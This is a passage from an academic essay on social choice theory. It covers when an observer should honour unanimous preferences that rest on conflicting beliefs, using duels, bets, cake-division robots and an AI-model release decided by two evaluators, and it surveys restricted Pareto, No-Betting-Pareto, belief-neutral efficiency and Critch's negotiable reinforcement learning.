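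This is harder to accept, because in ordinary political compromises each side also puts up with something it dislikes to get something it wants more. At least one of the duellists is badly wrong about his chances, whereas the cynics and the sentimentalists are not wrong about anything, and both groups will still be glad of the bridge once it is built. If their agreement should count and the duellists' should not, then conflicting beliefs discredit an agreement but conflicting values alone do not.

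### Consent and paternalism

Someone who rejects premise 2 can say that people have authority over their own affairs, so their shared preference counts because it is theirs, even if they have conflicting reasons for it. Both duellists have accepted the duel and are risking their own lives.

We generally let people act on their mistakes, so it isn't enough to answer that one of the duellists must be mistaken. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor argues that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy, though many people think that patients who choose a treatment because of either are choosing less autonomously. If he is right, an overconfident duellist's choice is as much his own as a well-informed one would be.

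This is a serious argument for letting the duel go ahead, but the Pareto principle requires the observer to *prefer* the duel. An observer can respect the duellists' decision without preferring the duel, just as a doctor can respect a patient's refusal of treatment while still thinking that treatment would be better.

Mongin separates preferences from decisions for a similar reason. If the people of L voted for the bridge, the vote could make building it legitimate. An observer who knows only what people prefer can't appeal to that legitimacy, because it would come from the vote. Mongin concedes that conflicting reasons probably create some difficulty for democracy too, but not enough to call it into question.

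A defender of the full principle may still find it paternalistic to set aside what everyone wants. Gilboa and colleagues reply that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, but they don't claim that the duel should not take place. The organisation in L is in a similar position, since it can decline to pay for a bridge without forbidding anyone to build one. This reply works less well for an observer with the power to prohibit, such as a regulator, whose refusal stops the parties from having something they all want.

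How paternalistic this is depends on why the observer disagrees. Mongin and Pivato describe a common objection that the Pareto principle extends people's authority from values to facts. On this view, utilities are neither correct nor incorrect, so the observer has to accept them, but can dispute probabilities by pointing to evidence. An observer who reasons this way could overrule people who all share the same belief by claiming to know better than any of them.

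Mongin makes a weaker claim. An observer can discount the duellists' agreement without taking a side or knowing how well either man shoots, because the two men's beliefs contradict each other. They can't both have more than a 5/6 chance of winning.

Existing law also overrides some preferences. Mongin quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who pointed out in 1947 that even sane adults are not allowed to eat and drink whatever they think best, or to sell themselves to pay for present consumption. The full principle is stronger than what most societies accept, though this doesn't prove that such limits are right.

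### Whether beliefs and values come apart

Mongin's argument depends on separating beliefs about what will happen from the values attached to the results. But the value of a result also depends on uncertain events. How good it would be for L to keep its old way of life depends on future harvests, prices and politics, so anyone who assigns a utility to that result has already guessed some probabilities.

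In economics, the ex post school rejects the Pareto principle for acts with uncertain results but keeps it for the results themselves. If every result is another uncertain prospect, the school has no obvious way to decide where the principle applies. Mongin considers this criticism powerful.

Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, showed that when a group combines its members' probabilities and utilities separately, describing the same situation in more detail can reverse the group's preference, even though no member's preference changes. Further detail can reverse it again, and the reversals may continue indefinitely.

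They illustrate this with an example in Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's collection *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*. Alice and Bob must either both have dessert or both skip it, and the menu doesn't describe the dessert. Skipping it is worth 0 to each of them. Having it is worth 8 to Alice and 4 to Bob, so dessert scores 12 if the group adds up utilities.

Now suppose they know that dessert will be either ice cream or pie. Alice puts the probability of pie at 3/4, and values pie at 16 and ice cream at −16. Bob puts the probability of ice cream at 3/4, and values ice cream at 16 and pie at −32. Their expected utilities for dessert are still 8 and 4. But if the group averages their probabilities, ice cream and pie are equally likely. Alice and Bob's total utility is 0 for ice cream and −16 for pie, so the expected total for dessert is now −8 and the group should skip it.

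If the ice cream could be chocolate or vanilla, the group's preference reverses again:

| | Chocolate | Vanilla | Pie | Expected utility of dessert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 68, with probability 1/8 | −100, with probability 1/8 | 16, with probability 3/4 | 8 |
| Bob | −136, with probability 1/2 | 320, with probability 1/4 | −32, with probability 1/4 | 4 |
| Group | −68, with probability 5/16 | 220, with probability 3/16 | −16, with probability 1/2 | 12 |

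The example is awkward for Mongin too. Under the first description, Alice and Bob both like dessert, and their agreement doesn't look spurious. Under the second, Alice wants dessert because she expects pie, which Bob hates, and Bob wants it because he expects ice cream, which Alice dislikes. Whether their agreement is genuine seems to depend on how detailed the menu is.

In his chapter in the collection by Fleurbaey and colleagues, John Broome avoids the problem by defining a result as a complete history of the world, which leaves nothing uncertain. He keeps the Pareto principle for histories but gives it up for prospects. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse accept that their reversals can't arise at that level, but object that no human could do the calculation. The full Pareto principle needs no such calculation, since Alice and Bob both want dessert under every description. Mongin and Pivato suggest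 that if the full principle is accepted in the end, it will be because it has no genuine ex post alternative.

In practice, an observer may be able to stop well short of complete histories. With the averages and totals used here, extra detail can change the group's score only if Alice and Bob disagree about how likely the details are and at least one of them cares about the difference. If they had agreed on the odds of chocolate and vanilla, given that dessert was ice cream, the score would have stayed at −8. The observer can therefore stop once Alice and Bob agree on the odds of any remaining details or neither cares how those details turn out. It may be hard to know when to stop, but it is easier than describing the whole of history.

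Hild, Jeffrey and Risse don't claim that their result vindicates the full principle. They point out that liberals want to respect unanimous preferences and also to tolerate, or even cherish, differences of opinion. The impossibility theorem implies that a society that does both must have irrational members or be irrational itself, at least by the standard of expected utility. They mention that one could avoid this conclusion by denying that groups have beliefs at all.

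### When other people bear the risk

Consent is most persuasive when the people who agree to a risk are the ones who face it. The duellists can accept the danger of being shot, but they can't accept it on behalf of a passer-by whom a stray bullet might hit. John Stuart Mill, in his classic defence of individual liberty, made an exception for conduct that harms others. The bridge might also affect people other than those who now want it. The first group expects the old way of life to disappear before the next generation, and the children who would grow up without it have not agreed to the bridge.

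In the release example, if the safeguards failed, most of the harm would fall on users and the public, and little on the two evaluators. The evaluators' preferences are judgements about risks to other people, so the observer has no reason to defer to them out of respect for their autonomy. The charge of paternalism is also much weaker, because an observer who overrules the evaluators to protect the public is not interfering in the evaluators' lives.

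Their agreement may still be useful evidence of whether release is a good idea. But if the observer relies on it and the release goes badly, people who took no part in the decision will be harmed.

One could try to restore the argument from consent by counting everyone at risk as a party. If all of them preferred release, overruling them would again need a justification. But the observer would have to ask them, because two evaluators who recommend release can't consent for anyone else. Unanimity would be rare among so many people, and the Pareto principle wouldn't apply if even one of them preferred to hold the model back.

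## Unanimity rules that set disputed beliefs aside

Mongin tentatively proposed restricting the Pareto principle to agreements in which the parties rank both the probabilities and the results in the same order. Most other proposals focus on the probabilities. They require the observer to follow a unanimous preference only when the dispute about probabilities is not decisive, but they differ on when it is decisive.

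These rules can be called belief-irrelevance conditions, though the term covers a family of rules rather than one standard axiom. Brandl (2020) notes in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* that the economist Yves Sprumont uses "belief irrelevance" for a different requirement, that a group's ranking of sure results should not depend on its members' probabilities.

### Agreement about results only

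In several works of the early 1980s, the economist Peter Hammond defended the ex post school, which applies the Pareto principle only to results. His observer maximises expected utility but has to respect unanimity only state by state. Mongin (2019) remarks in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* that this ignores the parties' probabilities and attitudes to risk. Hammond answered that the observer could still take account of their attitudes to risk, if these were ethically appropriate, and could use a separate procedure to combine their probabilities.

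The ex post principle doesn't rank release and holding back, because which is better depends on the state. It would apply if the developer could make a failure less harmful without making a success any less good. Both evaluators would then find the safer release better in the failure state and just as good in the other, so any observer who thought failure possible would have to prefer it to the original release.

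Hammond's own version adds up utilities. With equal weights, the observer then prefers release if the probability of failure is below about 27%, as under Harsanyi's formula. The ex post principle doesn't determine which probability of failure the observer uses. It could come from an average, a record of past incidents or the observer's own judgement, and it doesn't have to lie between the evaluators' 10% and 60%.

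The observer has this freedom even if the evaluators agree about everything. Suppose both put the probability of failure at 0.1 and its utility at −0.5. An observer who put the probability at 0.9 would calculate an expected utility of −0.35 for release and hold the model back, without violating the ex post principle. Mongin and Pivato explain that the ex ante and ex post principles are compatible when everyone uses the same probabilities, and this must include the observer.

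### Agreement on the probabilities

The restricted Pareto principle of Gilboa and colleagues gives the observer less freedom. They call an act a lottery if all parties assign the same probability to each of its possible results, even if they disagree about other events. The principle requires the observer to be indifferent between two lotteries if every party is.

They proved in 2004 that an observer who maximises expected utility satisfies this principle exactly when two equations hold:

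- p₀(E) = v₁p₁(E) + … + vₙpₙ(E), for every event E, where the weights v₁ to vₙ add up to 1
- u₀(r) = a₁u₁(r) + … + aₙuₙ(r), for every result r, apart from the choice of zero

The observer's probabilities are therefore a weighted sum of the parties' probabilities, and the observer's utilities are a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Under the full Pareto principle, both sums had to use the same weights, which made one party a dictator. Here the two sums can use different weights.

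It is surprising that the principle has any effect on how the observer combines disputed probabilities, since it applies only where the probabilities are not in dispute. The proof shows how this happens:

1. **Even chances.** Suppose every party gives an event G a probability of 1/2. Take two results that the observer doesn't consider equally good. One act gives the better result if G happens and the worse one if it doesn't, and another act does the reverse. Every party sees both acts as the same even chance and is indifferent, so the observer must be indifferent too. This is possible only if the observer also gives G a probability of 1/2.

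2. **Disputed events.** Suppose Evaluator 1 gives a probability of 0.1 both to the safeguards failing and to a strike at the data centre, and Evaluator 2 gives both events 0.6. Everyone considers a certain coin fair and unrelated to either event. Let G be the event that the coin lands heads and the safeguards fail, or that it lands tails and there is no strike. Evaluator 1 gives G a probability of ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = ½, and Evaluator 2 gives it ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = ½. By step 1, the observer must give it ½ as well, and so must consider a failure exactly as likely as a strike. The observer's probability for an event thus depends only on the parties' probabilities for it.

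3. **The weighted sum.** Similar mixtures show that this dependence is linear. If every party's probability for one event lies halfway between its probabilities for two others, the observer's must as well. Since everyone gives an impossible event a probability of 0, the observer's probability has to be a weighted sum of the parties'. Everyone gives a certain event a probability of 1, so the weights add up to 1.

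4. **Utilities.** Because agreed events can replace a roulette wheel, Harsanyi's theorem applies and gives the weighted sum of utilities.

Conversely, if both equations hold, the observer gives every agreed event its agreed probability and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all parties are.

The proof requires many agreed events. If the only two states were that the safeguards work and that they fail, the evaluators would agree only about the certain event and the impossible one, so the principle would place no limit on the observer's probability of failure. Gilboa and colleagues therefore assume that one can divide events as finely as one likes. Lyapunov's theorem then implies that, for any two events, there is a third whose probability is halfway between theirs for every party and for the observer. These halfway events serve as the coin in step 2. In practice, a roulette wheel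 that everyone trusts would provide enough of them.

Gilboa and colleagues add that restricted Pareto already implies a principle for parties who share the same values, so no separate one is needed. This principle, called common-taste Pareto, has a larger role in work such as *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), where the observer may keep a range of probabilities.

### What fixes the weights

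Under the 2004 theorem, the observer no longer has to copy one party but still can, for example by giving Evaluator 1 a weight of 1 and Evaluator 2 a weight of 0 in both sums.

The weights can also be negative. With weights of 1.1 and −0.1, the observer's probability of failure is 0.11 − 0.06 = 0.05, lower than either evaluator's. If failure is the only event about which the evaluators disagree, suitable weights can produce any probability of failure from 0 to 1. Similarly, because there are only three results, some weighted sum of the two evaluators' utilities can match any utilities the observer has. The theorem as it stands therefore rules out almost nothing in an example this small. Brandl points out that the claim about utilities is typically trivial when there are at least as many people as possible results.

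One remedy is to strengthen the unanimity conditions. Gilboa and colleagues mention that conditions from Harsanyi and Mongin would exclude either negative weights alone or both negative and zero weights. The observer's probability of failure would then lie between 0.1 and 0.6, and the utility of failure between −5 and −0.5 on the evaluators' common scale.

Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu obtain this result from a single condition in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2021). Their "belief-proof" Pareto condition applies only to unanimity under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They prove that this condition is equivalent to combining probabilities and utilities separately, each by a convex combination (a weighted average with no negative weights).

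In later work, Billot and Qu (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, split unanimity into two parts. The group must prefer one act to another if every member would do so with their own probabilities and the group's utilities, or with the group's probabilities and their own utilities. Suppose the group in the release example has the average probability of 0.35 and the average utility of −2.75. The expected utilities of release are then:

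- With their own probabilities and the group's utilities: 0.625 for Evaluator 1 and −1.25 for Evaluator 2
- With the group's probabilities and their own utilities: −1.10 for Evaluator 1 and 0.475 for Evaluator 2

The evaluators disagree in both cases, so neither part of the condition requires the group to prefer release. They originally agreed only because they differed in both respects at once.

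These conditions still don't determine the size of the weights, and restricted Pareto allows the weights to change whenever anyone's preferences change. Brandl fixes the weights with a condition on how a group's preferences change when someone joins. Suppose the group is indifferent between two acts, and the new member gives every result of each act the same probability as the group does. If the new member prefers one of the acts, the enlarged group must prefer it too.

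Brandl adds three conditions: a group of one has its only member's preferences, small changes in members' preferences have small effects on the group's, and nobody can impose a belief on the rest of the group. Each member then has positive weights that depend only on that member's preferences. Requiring that redundant acts not affect the ranking makes the weights constant, and treating all members alike makes the weights equal.

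The resulting rule averages probabilities and rescaled utilities. In the example, it favours releasing the model, whereas averaging without rescaling favours holding it back. Both methods satisfy restricted Pareto, so an observer who accepts that principle still has to decide how to compare the evaluators' utilities before knowing whether to release the model.

A different objection is that one principle shouldn't settle both sets of weights. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that choosing the observer's utilities is an ethical question, while choosing the observer's probabilities is a question about evidence. Their first Pareto principle applies only to acts based on events that even people with very different beliefs consider nearly equally likely. For example, people who disagree about how much rain will fall tomorrow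 might all give a 10% chance to each possible tenth decimal digit of the amount. In the limit, this principle makes the observer's utilities a weighted sum but doesn't restrict the observer's probabilities, much as Hammond proposed. Pivato and Tchouante also warn that restricted Pareto can count agreements about probabilities that would disappear if the parties shared their private information.

### One shared belief

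Restricted Pareto helps rank every possible act, which is useful to a government deciding whether to build nuclear power plants or go to war. Someone deciding only whether to object to a trade between willing parties needs much less than a full ranking. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for this purpose and illustrate it with two trades.

In one example, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so she swaps her banana for his apple, and each ends up with two of their favourite. In the other, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it doesn't, so each now expects $1.33 instead of $1.

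Economists can describe both trades with the same equations by treating "a dollar if oil is expensive" and "a dollar if oil is cheap" as two goods, like apples and bananas. But unlike Alice and Bob's tastes, Ann and Bill's beliefs about the oil price can't both be right. Ann gains on average only if the probability of a high price is above 1/2, and Bill only if it is below 1/2.

A choice passes the No-Betting-Pareto test if everyone it affects strictly prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is a single set of probabilities under which they would all still prefer it. Nobody has to believe those probabilities. The oil-price bet and the duel both fail because no such probabilities exist.

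The start-up example passes the test. Agnes thinks her company has a 90% chance of success but can't afford to risk her own $1 million. She asks Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, to put up the money in return for half of the profit. Barry thinks the chance of success is only 30%. He would gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million, so he is willing to invest if the chance is above about 18%. Agnes risks no money, so she gains from the deal at any chance above zero. The deal therefore makes sense for both of them at any chance from 30% to 90%.

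Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler show that one can run the test without looking for a shared belief. Such a belief exists exactly when, for every weighting of the parties, the weighted sum of their utilities rises in at least one state. In the oil-price bet, Ann gains exactly what Bill loses, so with equal weights the sum never rises.

The same result makes the test very easy to pass if everyone gains in some state. Both evaluators gain from release if the safeguards work, so a shared belief that the safeguards can't fail would always justify release. The test will therefore accept any release that all the evaluators prefer, as long as each considers a successful release better than holding back. In such cases it adds nothing to the ordinary Pareto principle, however much the evaluators disagree about the risk.

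Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler discuss this weakness. A trade that fails their test will pass if one adds a state in which it brings everyone eternal bliss, even if all parties give that state a probability of zero. They conclude that one must choose the states with care. They also defend using beliefs that nobody holds, arguing that if the parties' disagreement shows that some of them are wrong, they might all be wrong.

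Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, adds the restriction that the shared belief must match the parties' probabilities for any event on which they already agree. In his example, Alice and Bob buy a pillow for $90. They agree that there is a 10% chance it contains goose down, in which case they will resell it for $150 and split the profit. If it contains feathers, Alice loses $100 and Bob gains $10. If it contains polyester, Alice gains $10 and Bob loses $100. Alice thinks polyester is likely and Bob thinks feathers are, so each expects to gain $1.

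A shared belief can justify this bet only if it puts the chance of goose down above 60%, since otherwise Alice and Bob's combined expected gain is not positive. The No-Betting-Pareto test allows such a belief, but Qu's test doesn't because they both put the chance at 10%. Qu's restriction would also exclude the state of eternal bliss if everyone considered it impossible. The restriction makes no difference to the release example, where the evaluators disagree about the only event that matters.

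### Every belief that a party holds

A stricter approach is to check the choice against all of the parties' beliefs. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong check it against every mixture (weighted average) of those beliefs. In the release example, the mixtures are all the probabilities of failure from 0.1 to 0.6.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler describe two criteria that Brunnermeier and colleagues base on these mixtures. The first requires a set of weights for the parties' utilities, and ranks one option above another if its weighted sum of utilities has a higher expected value under every mixture. With equal weights, release has an average expected utility of 0.625 if the probability of failure is 0.1 and −1.25 if it is 0.6, so this criterion doesn't rank release against holding back.

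The second criterion needs no such weights. An option is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every mixture, some alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. It is belief-neutral efficient if no such alternative exists under any mixture. Options that have such an alternative under some mixtures but not others are neither.

In the example, release is belief-neutral efficient because Evaluator 2 prefers it to holding back at every probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.6. Holding back is neither belief-neutral efficient nor belief-neutral inefficient, because both evaluators prefer release if the probability is below 1/6 but disagree if it is higher. Calling release efficient is weaker than recommending it, since it means only that at least one evaluator prefers release at each probability in the range.

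Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, apply a related idea to the choice of a voting rule. Suppose some voters want to approve an amendment, others want to reject it, and everyone believes more than two-thirds of voters agree with them. They might all support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority for approval, because each group expects to win under it. Their agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense, since the two groups can't both have more than two-thirds of the votes.

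Nakada and colleagues start instead from a set of possible beliefs about how people will vote. They require that, under each belief in the set, at least one voter has a better than even chance of agreeing with the outcome. If no voter had such a chance, reversing every outcome would be at least as good for everyone. When the set consists of the mixtures of the voters' own beliefs, this requirement amounts to belief-neutral efficiency in a choice between the rule and its reverse.

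A two-thirds rule can fail this requirement. Suppose exactly five of nine voters will support the amendment, and every group of five is equally likely. The amendment will fail because it needs six votes. Each voter therefore has only a 4/9 chance of getting their way, so all nine would do better under a rule that always made the opposite decision. Nakada and colleagues prove that if the set contains every possible belief, only weighted majority rules that never produce a tie meet their requirement.

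Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test for a single choice. Everyone must prefer the choice under their own belief and under every other party's belief. They justify this as a requirement of good faith. If Ann's father asked her about the oil-price bet, she would have to admit that, by her own probabilities, Bill was making a mistake and she was taking advantage of it.

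Agnes and Barry's deal also passes this every-belief test. Gayer and colleagues change the example to show how the test differs from No-Betting-Pareto. Ada also thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success, but she would have to work 16 hours a day for three years. Babbage puts the chance at 30% and is happy to invest, but he wouldn't do the work himself at those odds. The deal passes No-Betting-Pareto because a shared belief of 90% would justify it for both of them. It fails the every-belief test because Babbage's 30% belief doesn't justify the work for Ada.

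### The rules applied to the release example

The release example resembles Ada's start-up, because Evaluator 1 supports release only because it thinks failure unlikely, just as Ada accepts the work only because she expects to succeed. The expected utilities of release are:

| | If the probability of failure is 0.1 | If it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1's utilities | 0.4 | −2.6 |
| Evaluator 2's utilities | 0.85 | 0.1 |

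The rules therefore give different verdicts on the evaluators' agreement:

| Rule | Verdict on release | Reason | What the observer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pareto principle | Required | Both evaluators prefer it | The parties' preferences |
| Ex post Pareto | Silent | Release is better in one state and worse in the other | How the parties rank the results |
| Restricted Pareto | Silent | The evaluators disagree about the probability of failure | The parties' preferences and which probabilities they share |
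| No-Betting-Pareto | Passes | A shared probability of 0.1 justifies it for both | The parties' preferences and utilities |
| Belief-neutral efficiency | Efficient, while holding back is unclassified | Evaluator 2 prefers release under every mixture | The parties' probabilities and utilities |
| Every-belief test | Fails | Evaluator 1's expected utility is −2.6 at 0.6 | The parties' probabilities and utilities |

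As with the bridge, a choice that fails one of these tests may still be right on other grounds.

An observer who averages probabilities and utilities separately will never override an agreement that passes the every-belief test. The score on the averages is the mean of the four expected utilities above, so it would have been positive if all four had been. The same is true of any other average with non-negative weights.

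This also makes it less worrying that restricted Pareto doesn't apply in some cases. Suppose both evaluators put the utility of failure at −0.5, but one puts its probability at 0.10 and the other at 0.11. The principle doesn't apply to release, because the probabilities differ. But any observer who uses the principle with non-negative weights will have a probability between 0.10 and 0.11, and will prefer release, as both evaluators do.

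### Errors and ways around the rules

Gayer and colleagues favour the No-Betting-Pareto test for practical use, partly because it blocks fewer trades and doesn't require the observer to know what anyone believes. They imagine a financial regulator who asks the parties to a large deal to list the possible states, what each party would gain or lose in each state, and one belief under which nobody would lose. The regulator would take the utilities from a standard list, treating a pension fund as more risk-averse than a hedge fund.

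The disadvantage is that the test can accept a choice based on a belief the parties have good reason to reject. In the release example, Evaluator 2 may have strong evidence that the probability of failure is 0.6. The test ignores this evidence because it requires only that some probability would justify release for both evaluators.

People can also get around the test by splitting a bet into stages. Suppose Ann puts the chance of a high oil price at 90% and Bill puts it at 10%, and they change their positions twice. Each entry in this hypothetical example shows a gain or loss compared with the start:

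| | High oil price | Low oil price |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann 0, Bill 0 | Ann 0, Bill 0 |
| After the first change | Ann +1, Bill +1 | Ann −4, Bill +1 |
| After the second change | Ann +2, Bill −2 | Ann −2, Bill +2 |

Both parties expect to gain from each change. A shared belief that the price will be high justifies the first change, and a shared belief that it will be low justifies the second. Yet the two changes together are a pure bet, which no shared belief can justify. Gayer and colleagues prove that this problem can't arise if every change only moves money between the parties. Here, the parties' total also changes, so someone else must be adding or removing money. The every-belief test doesn't have this problem, because each party's gains under a given belief add up across changes.

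The every-belief test can err in the other direction. Even if Evaluator 2's probability of 0.6 has no good basis, it prevents Evaluator 1's well-founded support for release from counting. Qu objects that tests based on all the parties' beliefs would forbid many more trades than his own test would and could depress economic activity.

It also depends on honest reports. Evaluator 2 wants the model released, and could make the agreement pass the test by reporting a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.6. Evaluator 1's expected utility at that probability would be 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, and all the other figures would be positive too. Evaluator 2 would recommend release either way, so the observer couldn't detect the lie from the recommendation.

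Some economists object to all of these rules. Billot and Vergopoulos (2014) find it puzzling that a weaker Pareto condition allows society to contradict a unanimous preference. Those who accept Mongin's argument about conflicting reasons see this as the purpose of the rules.

*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* raises a problem of consistency. It considers three conditions for a regulator of trades:

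- The regulator should not object to a trade between people with the same beliefs.
- If several unrelated trades each involve people with the same beliefs, the regulator should not object to all of them taking place side by side.
- If the regulator accepts two unrelated trades side by side, it should accept each one alone.

The only policy that satisfies all three is to allow every trade. For example, the conditions can lead the regulator to accept the oil-price bet. Ann could take her side of the bet with an oil producer who shares her beliefs but wants protection against low prices. Bill could take his side with an airline that shares his beliefs but wants protection against high prices. The regulator should accept both trades. But everyone would end up with the same money if Ann instead traded with Bill, and the producer with the airline. If the regulator must also accept these two trades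 separately, it must accept the bet between Ann and Bill.

A defender of belief-based tests can reject the third condition. Ann's trade with the producer protects someone from a risk, while her trade with Bill only creates one. If this difference matters, the regulator's decision to accept Ann's side of the bet should depend on who takes the other side.

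## Keeping unanimity by giving up a single group probability

Belief-irrelevance conditions let the observer set aside some unanimous preferences and still use one probability for each event and one utility for each result. Other repairs keep more of the parties' agreements by relaxing the standard of rationality for the observer, who may then value the same result differently in different states or use a range of probabilities.

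### Weights that depend on the state

An observer can respect every preference the two evaluators share by averaging their expected utilities, which gives release a value of 0.25. The impossibility theorem rules out this observer only because it assumes the observer must have a single probability of failure and a single scale of utilities.

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin drops that requirement. His observer still scores an act by adding up its value in each state, but may rank results differently from one state to another. The impossibility then disappears, because a sum of the parties' expected utilities with positive weights satisfies even the strong Pareto principle, whatever their views. Mongin also proves that only such sums satisfy it, provided there is at least one pair of acts that all parties rank the same way.

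Within each state, a party's weight is its overall weight multiplied by the probability it gives to that state. If the two evaluators have equal overall weights, their weights in each state are:

- If the safeguards fail: 0.1 to 0.6, or 1 to 6
- If the safeguards work: 0.9 to 0.4, or 9 to 4

People often have good reasons to value a result differently in different states. The standard example is that money can be worth a different amount to a person in states where they live than in states where they die. Here, though, each evaluator considers the harm equally bad whether it follows from a safeguard failure or from something else. Yet if the observer puts the probability of failure at 0.35, the same harm scores about −1.14 when the safeguards fail and −3.62 when they work. This difference comes entirely from the evaluators' disagreement about the probabilities.

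The observer also has no definite probability of failure. Only the product of a state's probability and a result's utility affects the ranking, so one can raise the first and lower the second without changing any choice. The following three observers rank all acts in the same order:

| Probability of failure | Utility of the harm if the safeguards fail | Utility of a successful release | Expected utility of release |
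|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | −1.14 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 3.25 | 0.25 |

This may not trouble a regulator who only has to choose between release and holding back, but it is a serious problem for one who must also publish a risk estimate, since 10% and 80% fit the regulator's choices equally well. This is why the solution does not impress Mongin, who remarks that Bayesianism "vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

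Mongin therefore tests a theory that allows utilities to vary with the state but still determines the probabilities. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed it in 1983. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind would ask people what they would prefer if they believed each state had a given probability, such as one half. The answers reveal a person's utilities in each state, which can be combined with their actual preferences to work out their actual probabilities. Mongin doubts that everyone could make sense of being asked what they would prefer if they held someone else's beliefs.

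Part of the impossibility returns if the observer must also respect unanimity in these hypothetical answers. Suppose both evaluators say what they would prefer if failure had a probability of one half. They then share a probability, so by Harsanyi's theorem the observer must use the same weights in both states. But their actual preferences require weights that differ between the states. The observer can meet both requirements only by giving one evaluator no weight.

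With more parties, the restriction applies only to states in which their utilities differ enough. Mongin imagines two vacationers, one adventurous and one quiet. In good weather, the first cares only about the choice between rock climbing and canoeing, and the second only about the choice between a picnic and a swim. In bad weather, neither cares which of the four they do. The observer may have to copy one vacationer's relative probabilities for different kinds of good weather, but has more freedom about bad weather. Mongin concludes that the paradox is only partly resolved.

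### Shifting the weights as evidence arrives

State-dependent weights have a natural interpretation when someone acts for the parties over time while learning about the state. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studies two parties who build a machine to act for both. The parties might be a couple who buy a domestic robot, or two nations that could share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones.

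The parties choose a policy, which is a plan for what the machine will do after any series of observations. They may have different utilities and different beliefs about how the world works and what the machine will observe. Critch assumes they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy is Pareto optimal if there is no other policy that both parties strictly prefer when each judges by their own beliefs before the machine starts.

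Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, such that the machine always chooses an action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

P₁ is the probability that Party 1 originally gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. E₁ is the action's expected utility for Party 1, according to Party 1's beliefs updated on those observations. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for Party 2. The machine must therefore judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs and shift weight towards the party whose predictions prove better.

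The proof has two main steps:

1. **A weighted sum.** The machine can choose at random between policies, so the pairs of expected utilities that it can give the two parties form a convex set, meaning one with no dents or holes. Every point on the outer edge of such a set maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities.

2. **An imaginary coin.** This weighted sum is also what the machine would maximise if a hidden coin had decided, with probabilities w₁ and w₂, whether Party 1 or Party 2 was right about both the facts and the values. As observations come in, the machine updates its probability for each side of the coin by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting weights by P₁ and P₂.

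If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁ always equals P₂, so the weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) restate the theorem and build a simple agent that behaves accordingly.

In the release example, a machine that starts with equal weights and then observes a failure must use weights of 1 to 6, as Mongin's observer does. Suppose the machine manages a series of releases, and each evaluator gives every release the same probability of failure as before, regardless of how the other releases turned out. After three failures in a row, the weights would be 1 to 216. Evaluator 1, who thinks failures are very harmful, would have almost no influence on the response to them.

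### The objection that this is a bet

In Critch's main example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob after seeing whether the cake looks red or green. Alice and Bob each assign a utility of 30 to the whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour itself.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each person gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. A robot with fixed weights can't follow it. It would share the cake if Alice's weight were between 1/3 and 2/3, and outside that range it would give the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 it could break ties by colour, but one of them would still expect no more than 20.

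The policy that Alice and Bob prefer is a bet on the colour. Whichever colour appears, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, so together they get 30 instead of the 40 they would have had by sharing. They could not both be better off on average under any single probability of red, so the policy fails the No-Betting-Pareto test. If an observer has no reason to approve the oil-price bet, then the observer has no reason to approve this policy for the cake either.

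Critch accepts that the machine settles bets. On his account, a policy is Pareto optimal only if it leaves no further bet that both parties would like to make through it. He admits that the result is a little counterintuitive, because the machine rewards the better predictor by giving more weight to that party's values. This is odd because the imaginary coin ties each party's beliefs and values together, so evidence for the beliefs counts as evidence for the values. But Evaluator 2 could be right that the safeguards would fail and wrong that the harm would be mild.

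The result is easier to defend when the parties stake only their own interests, as Alice and Bob do. Critch aims to make sharing an AI system more attractive than competing, and two nations are more likely to sign a sharing agreement if both expect to gain from it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) adds that such agreements may help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets have been settled. A nation that lost its bets, and with them most of its influence over the shared system, would have an obvious reason to withdraw.

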